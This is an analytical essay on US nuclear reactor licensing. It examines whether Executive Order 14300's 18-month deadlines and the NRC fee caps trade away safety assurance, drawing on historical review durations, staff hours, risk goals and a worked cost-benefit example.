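# Whether Speed Mandates in Nuclear Licensing Trade Away Safety Assurance

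## What a reactor licence review does and what the speed mandates require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and inspects them once they run. Before it allows a company to build or operate a commercial reactor, the agency must find that the reactor will adequately protect the public. Five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, head the agency. Its staff engineers and scientists do the reviews.

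On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 (EO 14300), *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Among other things, it directs the NRC to decide every application for a new reactor within 18 months. This is a speed mandate, meaning a deadline, fee cap or similar instruction from outside the reviewing staff that limits the time or cost of a licence review. Whether speed mandates trade away safety depends largely on whether a regulator can decide faster and still know as much about the reactor. Judging that requires some idea of what happens in a review, because part of the time is spent learning about the reactor and part is spent waiting.

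### One application, step by step

A company with a new reactor design usually starts talking to the NRC staff well before it files an application. In these voluntary pre-application talks, the company describes the design and the staff point out where existing rules fit it badly. The company may also submit topical reports, each covering a single technical matter, such as a fuel type or a computer model of the coolant. A later application can then cite the staff's finding instead of arguing the point again. Early talks move work out of the formal review, and the time spent on that work isn't counted in the review's length, so comparisons of review lengths can be misleading.

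The NRC staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the NRC accepts it and puts it on the docket, and the time limit for the review starts to run.

In the long middle stage of the review, specialists read the applicant's analyses, compare them with the regulations and sometimes run their own calculations. If they find a gap, they send a request for additional information (RAI), a formal question that the applicant must answer before the review can close. A review may therefore be slow because the reviewers are slow, or because the applicant filed an application with too little detail and takes months to answer questions about it.

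The staff then write a safety evaluation report, which records what they reviewed and why they found it acceptable. The report is most of the evidence outsiders have about the review. If it explains the staff's reasons only briefly, later readers have little to check.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel established by Congress, reviews the application and the staff's work and gives the commissioners its own view. EO 14300 directs the NRC to cut the committee to its legal minimum. Meanwhile, other staff prepare the environmental review, which covers matters such as water use, wildlife and alternatives to the project. A final rule of April 2026, the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026), lets them reuse general findings about effects common to many reactors.

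Neighbours, states and advocacy groups can contest a specific point in a hearing before a panel of administrative judges. These contested hearings used to wait for the end of the technical review, but they will run alongside it under a rule that the NRC completed in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Permission to build a reactor has also traditionally required a mandatory hearing, held even if nobody objects, to examine whether the staff did their job. Finally, the commissioners vote, and if a majority agree that the reactor meets the law's requirements, the staff issue the licence.

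### Three kinds of approval, one standard

The older licensing route has two reviews. The NRC grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and the company applies for an operating licence once the design is final. A combined licence covers construction and operation in a single decision, so the design has to be finished at the outset. A reactor vendor can also seek a design certification, which is NRC approval of a standard design for use at more than one site. Later applicants can cite that approval.

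A quoted review time may cover only part of the licensing process. For instance, the NRC reports that it finished the construction permit review for TerraPower's Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, in 18 months against a plan of 27. That permit allows construction to start from a preliminary design. A separate review, with its own schedule, assesses whether the completed plant is safe to run.

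Whatever the route, the NRC must have reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. The statute gives no numerical definition of "reasonable assurance" or "adequate protection". Adequate protection allows some risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate, but may do so when it considers going beyond that level. Reasonable assurance means that reviewers have good grounds for believing the plant reaches the adequate level, so a plant that does reach it still fails the test if the evidence is too weak. The grounds can be looser for a construction permit, because the company may leave some safety questions open if there is reasonable assurance that it will settle them before construction ends.

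EO 14300 leaves this statutory standard in place, as an executive order must. But the President also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits, focus its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The NRC's detailed rules for applying the standard are therefore changing at the same time as its review deadlines, so a faster approval in 2027 could be due to either change.

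### What Congress required and what the President ordered

Congress was pressing the NRC to work faster well before the order. The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*, which became law in 2019, requires the NRC to keep milestone schedules, which are target dates for finishing the safety evaluation on each kind of request. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 went further and set actual deadlines, but only for a narrow class of new reactors.

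Section 207 of the ADVANCE Act applies only to combined licences. The application must cite a certified design, or one substantially similar to a design that the NRC has already licensed. The site must be one where a licensed commercial reactor operates or used to operate, or a similar site right next to it. The applicant must not be under an NRC order that suspends or revokes a licence. If these conditions are met, the NRC has 18 months from docketing to finish the safety evaluation report and the environmental review, two years to finish the hearings and 25 months to reach a final decision, in each case "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress therefore set its deadlines for the easiest cases, repeat designs at established sites, and still left the agency room to miss them. For everything else, the Act more generally requires "efficient and timely" reviews and requires the NRC to revisit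 its milestone schedules at least every three years.

EO 14300 has none of these limits. Section 5(a) directs the NRC to write fixed deadlines into its regulations. They allow at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate "a new reactor of any type" and at most one year for a decision on an application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC is to adopt shorter periods where it can, and it may pause a deadline only for "applicant failure".

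For a repeat design on an old site, the President cut the time allowed for a final decision from the 25 months set by Congress to 18. The ADVANCE Act sets aside those seven months, after the safety evaluation, for finishing the hearing and taking the vote. To meet the 18-month deadline, either the staff must finish the safety evaluation earlier or the hearing must run in parallel with it. The same deadline applies to a first-of-a-kind reactor on a new site, for which Congress had set no comparable deadline.

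When the clock starts and stops is not entirely settled. Under the order, it starts with "the first required step in the regulatory process". Several commenters argued that this must mean the day the NRC receives the application. The agency disagreed and counts from the day it accepts a complete application, which excludes the acceptance check and all earlier talks. The NRC's current milestone schedules end at the final safety evaluation, although the agency acknowledges that the order refers to the final decision. The schedules also allow 18 months for a construction permit and another 18 for the operating licence that follows, so a reactor on the two-step route could meet every current milestone and still spend three years under staff review.

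### What happens when the clock runs out

Under both Acts, a missed date triggers reporting requirements. The NRC's senior manager, the Executive Director for Operations, has 30 days to inform the commissioners. If the delay passes 90 days, the Commission must send Congress an explanation and a plan for finishing.

To enforce the deadlines, Section 5(a) of the order calls for caps on the fees the NRC charges applicants. The NRC bills by the hour, at $337, or $154 for reviews of advanced reactors (a category that probably includes most new designs). The caps took effect on 1 October 2026 through the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Each kind of request has a cap, and the staff must set a lower one for the particular application where practicable.

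The rule lists a full-rate and a reduced-rate cap for each kind of new-reactor approval. The two caps for each approval appear to be based on the same staff hours and contract costs, so dividing the difference between them by the $183 difference in hourly rates gives the number of staff hours used to calculate them.

| Approval | Cap, full rate | Cap, advanced reactors | Staff hours behind the cap |
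|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | about 45,500 |
| Operating licence | $21.7 million | $10.7 million | about 60,000 |
| Combined licence, no earlier approvals | $30.1 million | $14.6 million | about 85,000 |
| Combined licence citing a certified design | $21.0 million | $10.4 million | about 58,000 |
| Design certification, no earlier approvals | $33.6 million | $17.0 million | about 90,700 |

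By the NRC's own figure, one employee works 1,481 productive hours a year, so 85,000 hours is the work of about 38 people for 18 months. In principle, the agency could meet a tighter deadline without reducing scrutiny by assigning twice as many people to a review for half as long, although work can be divided this way only up to a point. A fee cap, by contrast, affects the total hours, because the applicant does not pay for hours above it.

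The NRC based the caps on the cost of past reviews, excluding outliers and subtracting efficiencies, some of which it only expects to achieve. If it doesn't achieve those expected efficiencies, reviewers will reach the cap while doing no more work than their predecessors did.

If the costs of a review reach the fee cap, the NRC says the review will continue. Neither the applicant nor other licence holders, through their annual fees, pay the excess, so taxpayers presumably do. The agency can raise a cap only for applicant failure, which means that a diligent applicant could have avoided the problem, the NRC did not cause it, and it will bring substantial delay or a significant increase in work. A government shutdown does not count as applicant failure.

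Some commenters warned that staff would grow reluctant to take up issues that might take a review over its cap, and that applicants, no longer paying for extra hours, might work more slowly. The NRC replied that the caps will push staff to identify the safety-significant issues early, and that applicants will want to avoid a finding of failure. Neither side has data yet, since the caps are only two months old. The worry about applicants looks weaker, because a company waiting for a licence loses money with every month of delay. The sums that might deter staff are small. An overrun of 10,000 hours at the full rate would cost the NRC about $3.4 million out of a budget of $971.5 million. If the caps change how staff review reactors, it will more likely be through their managers, who will monitor each review's schedule and resources with dashboards and project controls. The fee rule imposes no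 matching cost on the agency for a review that closes on time and under budget but leaves an important question unasked.

A missed deadline does not become an approval under either Act's schedule provisions, section 5(a) or the fee rule, and the Atomic Energy Act still requires the safety finding. If the NRC adopts fixed deadlines, a company whose 18 months ran out would still have no licence. The NRC plans to continue the review but stop charging for it on the day the deadline passes, even if the fees are still below the cap. A refusal is also a final decision, so the NRC could in theory meet any deadline by refusing every application it had not finished reviewing. The wording of the order discourages this, since the deadlines "must allow a reasonably diligent applicant to navigate the licensing process successfully". Reviewers who run short of time can therefore miss the deadline, refuse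 the application, or approve it on less evidence than they would have liked. Missing the deadline is embarrassing, and refusing invites a dispute. Safety critics fear the third option, which is also the hardest to detect from outside.

### How far the mandates are in force

Less of section 5(a) is in force than one would think from the public argument. The NRC changed its milestone schedules to match the 12- and 18-month periods, effective 23 May 2025, the day of the order, and the fee caps now apply. But the agency has not set the fixed deadlines. In its June 2026 fee rule, it put them off to "a future rulemaking", and it still gave that answer on its review schedules web page on 1 December 2026.

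The order gave the NRC nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish them. But the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters in September that the overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The NRC has already completed a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier authorisations of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The largest piece, a rewrite of the reactor licensing rules that officials say could save up to $1.86 billion, was still a proposal in July, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

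The 18 months is for now a target, backed by reports to Congress and fee caps. Reviewers still feel pressure to meet it. They have worked to these schedules since the order came out, and a missed milestone is awkward to explain to Congress whether or not a regulation requires it.

### Why safety and safety assurance can move separately

A reactor's safety depends on how likely it is to have an accident and how bad the accident would be. Safety assurance is justified confidence that the reactor is safe enough, so it depends on the evidence and on who has examined it. A review can change the reactor if an RAI reveals a flaw and the company fixes it. If there is no flaw to find, the review adds only to what people can justifiably believe about the reactor.

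A hurried review can weaken safety assurance even if most of the reactors it approves are sound. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1 application in 20 contains a serious design error, and that a thorough review catches 90% of these errors while a hurried review catches 60%. If companies fix every error the staff catch, 1 reactor in 200 will still have a serious error after a thorough review, compared with 1 in 50 after a hurried one. A reactor is then four times as likely to have such an error after a hurried review, but 98 in 100 will still be sound. One sound reactor therefore doesn't show that hurried reviews provide as much assurance as thorough ones.

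Operating experience is slow to reveal whether poor reviews have made reactors less safe. The usual measure of risk is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that one reactor has an accident that damages its fuel. Suppose a hundred reactors each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000, and poor reviews have let the frequency rise to 1 in 10,000 at another hundred. Over ten years, the chance of no core damage at all is about 99% for the first group and about 90% for the second. Both groups would probably go the full ten years without core damage, so an observer would learn almost nothing from that record about which group had the poor reviews.

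The distinction between safety and assurance also supports the case for faster reviews. If staff spend thousands of hours on matters that could never lead to an accident, the NRC can cut those hours and lose hardly any assurance. A new design may be safer than any reactor now running, for example because it cools itself without pumps. Reviewers still have less evidence about it, because nobody has operated one. A review can therefore be shorter without being worse, and a good safety record is only weak evidence that the reviews were sound.

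Licensing delays are easy to see. The summary at the front of the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), which covers April to June, starts with the timeliness of licensing actions, then covers inspection hours, staffing and money. It has no figure for the quality of the reviews.

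## How long reviews took and what they cost

Before 2025 the NRC usually took between four and nine years to certify a reactor design or issue a combined licence. The length of a review doesn't show how much work the reviewers did or who was waiting for whom, but advocates of speed mandates tend to treat all of those years as delay that a deadline could remove.

Four measures of a review's length and cost are easy to confuse. Calendar time runs from the application to the decision. Staff hours measure the reviewers' work. Applicant time is the part of the calendar time when reviewers wait for the company to answer a question, run a test or finish its design. A deadline or fee cap doesn't make that design any more complete. The cost of delay is what the company loses because the decision comes later, which can be far more than the review fees, or nothing if the company wasn't ready to build.

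### Design certifications

The NRC's March 2016 staff report *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews* gives the dates of the certification reviews up to then. The reviews varied widely in length, as four of them show.

| Design | Application filed | Safety review | Application to certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP600 | June 1992 | 69 months | 90 months |
| AP1000 | March 2002 | 27 months | 46 months |
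| AP1000 amendment | May 2007 | 43 months | 55 months |
| ESBWR | August 2005 | 63 months | 109 months |

Westinghouse's AP600 relies on gravity and other natural forces, rather than powered pumps, to cool the reactor in an accident. The NRC had never certified such a design, so it had to settle several policy questions and did more of its own testing than usual. The first review of the AP1000, an enlarged AP600, took about half as long, partly because the NRC reused earlier findings and assigned the same reviewers where it could.

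The gain didn't last. Sixteen months after the AP1000's certification, Westinghouse applied to amend it, largely to fill in details it had left open. Meanwhile, builders in China were putting up AP1000s and finding things to change. The NRC approved the amended design, the one American utilities set out to build, nearly ten years after the first application. People can cite the AP1000 as evidence that the NRC works quickly or slowly, depending on whether they count the 46 months to the original certification or the ten years to the amended one.

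The NRC and General Electric-Hitachi both contributed to the length of the review of the company's ESBWR design, which took 109 months. The NRC rewrote its licensing regulation in the middle of the review, moved the work to a new office with different reviewers, and sent more questions at once than the company could handle. General Electric-Hitachi changed the design late to suit prospective customers. In 2011, the NRC asked for more evidence on the steam dryer because of experience at operating plants.

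The NRC planned 42-month safety reviews for later designs. South Korea's APR1400, which the agency accepted for review in March 2015, was the first large reactor on this schedule. Three years in, the staff seemed on course to finish in about 44 months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). The staff finished reviewing NuScale's small reactor within the planned 42 months, in August 2020, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The 42 months exclude the rulemaking that turns a favourable review into a certification, which NuScale received in January 2023, six years after it applied.

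Even the starting date of a review can be disputed. General Electric filed its application for an older design, the ABWR, in pieces between September 1987 and March 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts from the first piece and gets a review time of 9.6 years, while the NRC counts from the last and gets 8.2.

### Combined licences and construction permits

A combined licence that cites a certified design should need less work. The NRC's nominal schedule for one was 44 months: two for the acceptance check, 30 for the review and 12 for the hearing. The licence for Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first new reactors completed under a combined licence, took 47 months. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) puts the same review at about three and a half years, because it starts the count five months later, and compares it with an estimate of two to two and a half years. The licence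 was therefore three months late against the NRC's schedule and at least a year late against that estimate. Finan and the NRC both attribute the delay mainly to the wait for the AP1000 amendment.

The combined licence for the South Texas Project took 101 months. During the review, the reactor vendor changed from General Electric to Toshiba, which raised questions about foreign ownership and the applicant's finances. Several other combined licences took between six and nine years. Finan attributes much of that time to applicants cutting their spending as the market turned against them, and she concludes that these reviews don't show what schedule was possible then.

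Approvals also take years outside the United States. Signal49 Research's *Time to Build* (2026) reports that an environmental assessment and the licences to build and run a plant take about eight years in the United States and France, and are expected to take 7.7 years in Canada.

Under the older two-step route, construction permits took an average of 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The regulator then was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. During the 1960s its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. It issued five construction permits in 1966 and 23 in 1968, according to the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. Opponents also mounted major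 interventions in more hearings, up from one in 1966 to nine in 1970.

After a federal court required an environmental review for each plant, the AEC and the engineering firms expected the extra work to add two years. By 1973 the AEC was reporting that this work took less than ten months on average, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. A year later the AEC said it had cut the whole construction permit review to 19 months, a figure that the society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* repeats. The AEC issued 23 permits in 1974, as many as in 1968.

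The AEC had good reason to make its own record look good. But if the 19 months is roughly right, an 18-month construction permit is much less novel than an 18-month combined licence. The AEC reviewed preliminary designs, mostly for a familiar kind of water-cooled reactor, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led the NRC to tighten its requirements. Even so, a modern construction permit is fairly compared with an old one, not with the ten years of the AP1000.

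### Staff hours and fees

The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) is the best record of the effort behind these durations. It compiles the staff hours for completed reviews. The last column shows the cost of the average number of hours at $317 an hour, the rate for fiscal 2024. An early site permit approves a site before the company has applied to build on it.

| Approval | Reviews | Lowest hours | Average hours | Highest hours | Average staff cost |
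|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification | 6 | 108,000 | 179,395 | 257,104 | $57 million |
| Combined licence | 8 sites | 44,269 | 89,261 | 178,160 | $28 million |
| Early site permit | 6 | 14,626 | 29,104 | 64,940 | $9 million |

Contractors added an average of $5 million to the cost of each combined licence review and $2.8 million to each early site permit review. The NRC gives no contractor costs for certifications, so the $57 million figure for those reviews is probably a little low. All the figures leave out pre-application work, which can be considerable.

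The average certification took about 121 person-years of work, by the NRC's count of productive hours. That equals about 35 people working full time for 42 months. To do the same work in 18 months, the NRC would need about 81 people.

The fee caps of October 2026 look low compared with this record. The cap for a certification with no earlier approvals is based on half the historical average of staff hours, and on fewer hours than the NRC spent on the quickest of the six reviews. The cap for a combined licence that cites a certified design is based on about a third fewer hours than the average for all combined licences. Some of the hours spent on past reviews were surely avoidable, though perhaps not as many as the caps leave out.

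### The industry's evidence that reviews grew

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that reviews became more expensive even as the NRC gained practice. The Institute has a financial interest in the question because its members pay the fees, but it works largely from the NRC's own records.

In a 2018 report, the Nuclear Energy Institute adjusted the fees for each certification review for inflation to 2017 dollars, including pre-application fees. The fees rose from $24.1 million for the System 80+ and $32.1 million for the ABWR, both certified in 1997, to $41.0 million for the AP600, $55.4 million for the AP1000 with its amendment, and $78.4 million for the ESBWR. Two unfinished reviews, of the French-designed EPR and Mitsubishi's US-APWR, had already cost $90.6 million and $94.8 million. The institute says costs rose by more than a factor of four, which slightly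 overstates its own figures. The most expensive review cost 3.9 times as much as the least expensive, or about 3.3 times as much among completed certifications.

The number of questions the staff asked rose too, from 2,317 for the ABWR to 9,044 for the US-APWR. Nearly three years into the later APR1400 review, they had asked only 2,378. They had begun to rely more on audits, in which reviewers examine the company's working documents directly and don't have to put every question in writing.

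Fewer questions did not clearly lower the cost of a review. NuScale paid about $28 million in the first 14 months of its review, or $2 million a month. In 2018 it expected to pay $55–65 million for the review and rulemaking, or $67–77 million including the $12 million it had spent on eight years of pre-application talks. The institute thought this far too much for a design with a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. The comparison gives that view some support, but the number of systems is only a rough guide to the work involved, because reviewers spend much of their time on features that nobody has built before.

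The industry's data on existing reactors avoid that problem, since the same kinds of request recur. A power uprate is permission to run a reactor at a higher output, and the NRC has approved more than 170 of them. Csontos (2024), in *Industry Power Uprate Task Force*, compares how reviews of the three kinds changed over time:

| Kind of uprate | Calendar time | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
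| Small, from more accurate measurement | more than doubled | more than doubled | 5 times |
| Medium, within the plant's existing margins | stable | about tripled | about 3 times |
| Large, with major equipment changes | about doubled | about tripled | about 7 times |

Csontos gives neither starting values nor any adjustment for inflation, so the hours are more informative than the costs. Calendar time alone can be misleading, since reviews of medium uprates took as long as before while the work on them tripled.

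Licensing can also take longer when a company files related applications one after another. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, three successive reviews took 23, 18 and 9 months, a total of 50. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2025) estimates that a combined application could take 24 months. Most of that reduction would come from overlapping the reviews, so it needn't involve less scrutiny.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?* claims that a second licence renewal, which extends a reactor's permitted operating life from 60 to 80 years, was taking 50% more resources than a first one, although it covered only a fraction of the programmes. This trend looks worst for the NRC, though older plants may deserve harder questions about ageing. The institute conceded that its public data were somewhat dated. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024) later credited the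 agency with a new approach to renewals that would save thousands of hours.

### The NRC's reply

The NRC responds that applicants were responsible for many of the months and a good share of the hours, and its 2016 report describes the cases. AREVA, the French company behind the EPR, often answered questions late or inadequately and kept revising chapters that the staff had already reviewed, which the staff then had to review again. The staff revised the schedule six times before AREVA suspended the application in 2015. Mitsubishi filed 163 technical reports in support of the US-APWR, 116 of them after the first year of the review. In 2013 it asked to slow the work so that its engineers could help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident.

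These are the two most expensive reviews in the industry's table. The Nuclear Energy Institute assumed that applications were of fairly consistent quality, because companies model them on earlier successes and work under quality programmes that the NRC has approved. The experience with the EPR and the US-APWR makes that hard to believe. Without those two reviews, the upward trend is weaker but doesn't disappear.

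The NRC is an interested party as well, and it describes failings of its own. The US-APWR review started slowly because the agency hadn't budgeted for it. In the EPR review, the staff introduced a two-stage procedure for answering questions. It created more work without settling issues any faster, and the staff later dropped it.

In 2016, the NRC staff proposed reporting two durations to separate the agency's own delays from others. If an applicant paused a 42-month review for a year, the "NRC safety review duration" would be 42 months and the "total review duration" would be 54. This would improve on a single figure, but the agency would decide which delays were its own, so an outsider would want to see the dates of each question and answer.

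NuScale is the NRC's best case. The company applied before it had finished the piping design or the tests of an important emergency cooling valve, and it made substantial changes during the review. It asked for 60 days to answer each question, where the staff had proposed 30, and met its own target about 70% of the time. The staff still finished on schedule, but they made up for the unfinished design by working many more hours than they had planned. The NRC admits that it gave NuScale no estimate of resources at the start and that it overran its internal estimates without proper early warning. With a fee cap as well as a deadline, the agency would have to pay for such extra hours itself.

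### The amendments at Vogtle

Reviews continue after the NRC issues a licence. It licensed Vogtle's two new reactors in February 2012 and had completed 222 further licensing actions for them by August 2023. Of these, 195 were requests to amend the licence (Nist and Lopez-Santiago 2024, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*).

The cause is the combined licence, which fixes a finished design before anyone has built it. When builders find that something doesn't fit, the company may need the NRC's permission to change it. If the change affects the most important tier of the certified design, the company also needs an exemption from the certification rule, as it did for 104 of the 195 requests. According to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*, the NRC had also let developers put off until after licensing any changes that would not alter its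 safety findings, which left a large backlog.

Some requests did not change the reactor. One test in the licence required pressurising a tank with nitrogen. The plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready, and compressed air would work just as well, but the company still had to apply for an amendment and an exemption. Another provision required an inspection of certain cables in their final position before the reactor could load fuel, but the cables couldn't be installed until after the fuel was in. The amendment to that provision was approved in 52 days, the fastest of all.

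The average review grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, then got shorter after managers set targets in 2017. Roberts, speaking for Vogtle's licence holder in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, gives an average of 223 days and a median of 184 for 2012 to 2022, counted from filing.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay to construction, because it nearly always approved requests by the date the company had asked for. This doesn't fully rule out delay, since a company that expects an amendment to take six months will ask six months ahead and plan its work around the wait. On the industry's side, Nichol (2022), in *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned*, attributes 11 months of delay to the design approval and eight to the licence. Both delays came before the main construction work, so the two accounts are compatible.

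### Fees and the price of waiting

NRC fees are a small part of what a reactor costs. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), Bradford, then an NRC branch chief, wrote that designers of large reactors had recently paid the agency $50–75 million for a certification. Congress's auditors estimated that designing a reactor and getting it certified or licensed costs up to $1–2 billion in total. One developer of a small reactor had invested about $300 million but had paid the NRC only $4 million, all for pre-application talks.

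The share is even smaller for a finished plant. Vogtle's two reactors cost more than $30 billion. At the 2024 hourly rate, an average combined licence review, including contractors, would cost about $33 million, and the 143,000 hours that the NRC had spent on inspections at Vogtle by mid-2022 would cost about $45 million. Together, these are roughly a quarter of 1% of the cost of the reactors.

Waiting can cost much more than the fees. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a start-up spends $5 million a month on staff, laboratories and rent. Over a 42-month review it spends $210 million, nearly four times the fee for an average certification, and it may have nothing to sell in the meantime. A decision one year sooner would save it $60 million. Delay can cost a utility in the middle of construction even more. If it has already spent $10 billion borrowed at 6% interest, each month of delay adds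 $50 million in interest.

These sums apply only when the review is what delays the company. A start-up that is still testing its safety valves would spend most of that $5 million a month anyway. But for a company with a finished design and a customer, time matters more than fees. The reduced hourly rate for advanced reactors would cut the average certification bill from $57 million to about $28 million, saving the hypothetical start-up about as much as a decision six months earlier would.

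## Whether the effort was out of proportion to the risk

Advocates of speed mandates argue that the long reviews added little safety because the reactors were already far safer than the NRC requires. This claim concerns both the size of the risk and how much of it a review removes.

### How safe the NRC wants reactors to be

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the history of the safety goals its commissioners adopted in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. For people within 10 miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. A method the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors turns these goals into yearly risk limits of 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal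 cancer.

Health effects are awkward to calculate for every design decision, so the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. The main one is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. A hundred reactors at that level would average one core damage accident a century. The 1986 guideline for a large release of radioactive material is 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

The NRC estimates that the risks of new designs are a tenth of those for operating reactors, or lower. In the 1990s the industry aimed for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 for new designs, a goal the commissioners applauded but refused to make a requirement. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of existing plants already did better than the health goals required, and conceded that excessively strict rules might be the reason.

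The commissioners meant the goals as a test of the regulations as a whole, and they judge adequate protection case by case, so a reactor that meets the goals doesn't automatically qualify for a licence. The goals also leave out contaminated land, which was a large part of the harm at Chernobyl and Fukushima. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to broader risk measures.

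### Where the low figures come from

Nobody can measure a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 a year by watching reactors, so analysts calculate it in a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They work out which equipment and operator actions would have to fail for the fuel to be damaged, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results.

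Small assumptions can change a risk estimate a great deal. Suppose that a pipe breaks once a century and that either of two valves can then prevent core damage. Each valve fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both valves fail once in a million attempts, and the chance of core damage from this sequence is 1 in 100 million a year. If instead 1 failure in 20 has a cause that disables both valves, such as deposits from the water, the chance is about 1 in 2 million a year, which is 50 times as high.

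Analysts can take the 1 in 20 from maintenance records if many plants have used the valve for decades, but for a new valve they have to use the figure for a similar part or their own judgement. The total also leaves out any path that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is. Both weaknesses are worst for a design with no operating history.

NuScale's small reactor relies on five emergency cooling valves of a new type, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that wear or fouling could disable several together. The reactor's risk assessment also left out a kind of accident that the committee considered important. The committee's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) says that the calculated risk was far below the safety goals but that such results "cannot be validated with confidence at this time".

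Using a low core damage frequency to argue for a lighter review is therefore somewhat circular, since the figure is one of the applicant's claims that the review is supposed to check. The reactor's small size is a stronger argument. Judging by electrical output, one 50-megawatt NuScale module holds roughly a twentieth as much radioactive material as an AP1000. That limits the harm from an accident even if the probability estimates are wrong, although a full NuScale plant would have up to 12 modules.

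### The case that reviews were too large

The reviews of these supposedly safer designs were still very large. In its 2018 report, the Nuclear Energy Institute found that they generally required at least as much detail as reviews of the previous generation. It complained that NRC staff asked for information they didn't need for a safety finding, reopened matters they had already approved, and checked designs against redundant requirements. It also argued that this can harm safety, because reviewers who spend their time on minor systems have less time for major ones, and a needless burden can keep a safer reactor off the market.

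Some of the burden came from rules written for other kinds of reactor. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, NuScale needed 17 exemptions from NRC rules. For instance, the rule on control-room staffing is based on large conventional reactors, so a NuScale plant would need an exemption to use the number of operators the company recommends. The institute, which campaigns for reform, wants designers to be able to show how they meet each safety objective instead of seeking exemptions. This would save work, but an exemption can also mark a real departure from normal practice. NuScale needed one because its reactor could restart its chain reaction after shutdown if a control rod stuck. Most ACRS members accepted the low risk, but some thought the company should have strengthened the design.

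Delaying a reactor can also cause deaths if dirtier plants supply the power instead. When the ACRS proposed the first version of the safety goals in 1980, it used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. An AP1000 running 90% of the time generates nearly that much electricity in a year. By that estimate, replacing it with coal for a year would kill about 9 to 175 people.

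The estimate is more than 45 years old, and coal plants have become cleaner. In much of the United States today, gas is more likely than coal to replace the power from a delayed reactor. Gas causes far less air pollution, but a year of gas power in place of an AP1000 would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If wind or solar filled the gap, or if the company wasn't ready to build, a longer review would cause few or no deaths.

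### A worked example

The NRC puts a dollar value on each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided. A person-rem is a unit of total dose, so a thousand people who each receive one rem receive 1,000 person-rem between them. The current value in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* is $7,300, with a range of $4,300 to $10,700. The agency calculates the $7,300 by multiplying a value of $12.6 million per life by the estimated chance of fatal cancer, 5.8 in 10,000 for each person-rem. It may use such calculations only for safety measures beyond adequate protection, so the following example compares effort with risk but isn't a licensing test.

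Suppose that reviewers want to spend an extra 10,000 hours on an unfamiliar part of a design.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra work | $3.37 million | NRC's full hourly rate of $337 |
| Chance that it finds a serious flaw, which the company fixes | 1 in 5 | invented |
| Core damage frequency that the flaw adds | 1 in 100,000 a year | invented |
| Share of core damage accidents with a large release | 1 in 10 | the most that the NRC's containment objective allows |
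| Total dose from a large release | 5 million person-rem | invented |
| Operating life | 60 years, no discounting | invented |

Fixing the flaw would prevent an average of 5 person-rem a year, or 300 over the reactor's life, worth $2.19 million. Since the extra work has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the flaw, its expected benefit is about $440,000 per reactor. The work would pay for itself if companies built about 8 reactors to the design, or between 5 and 13 across the NRC's range of values.

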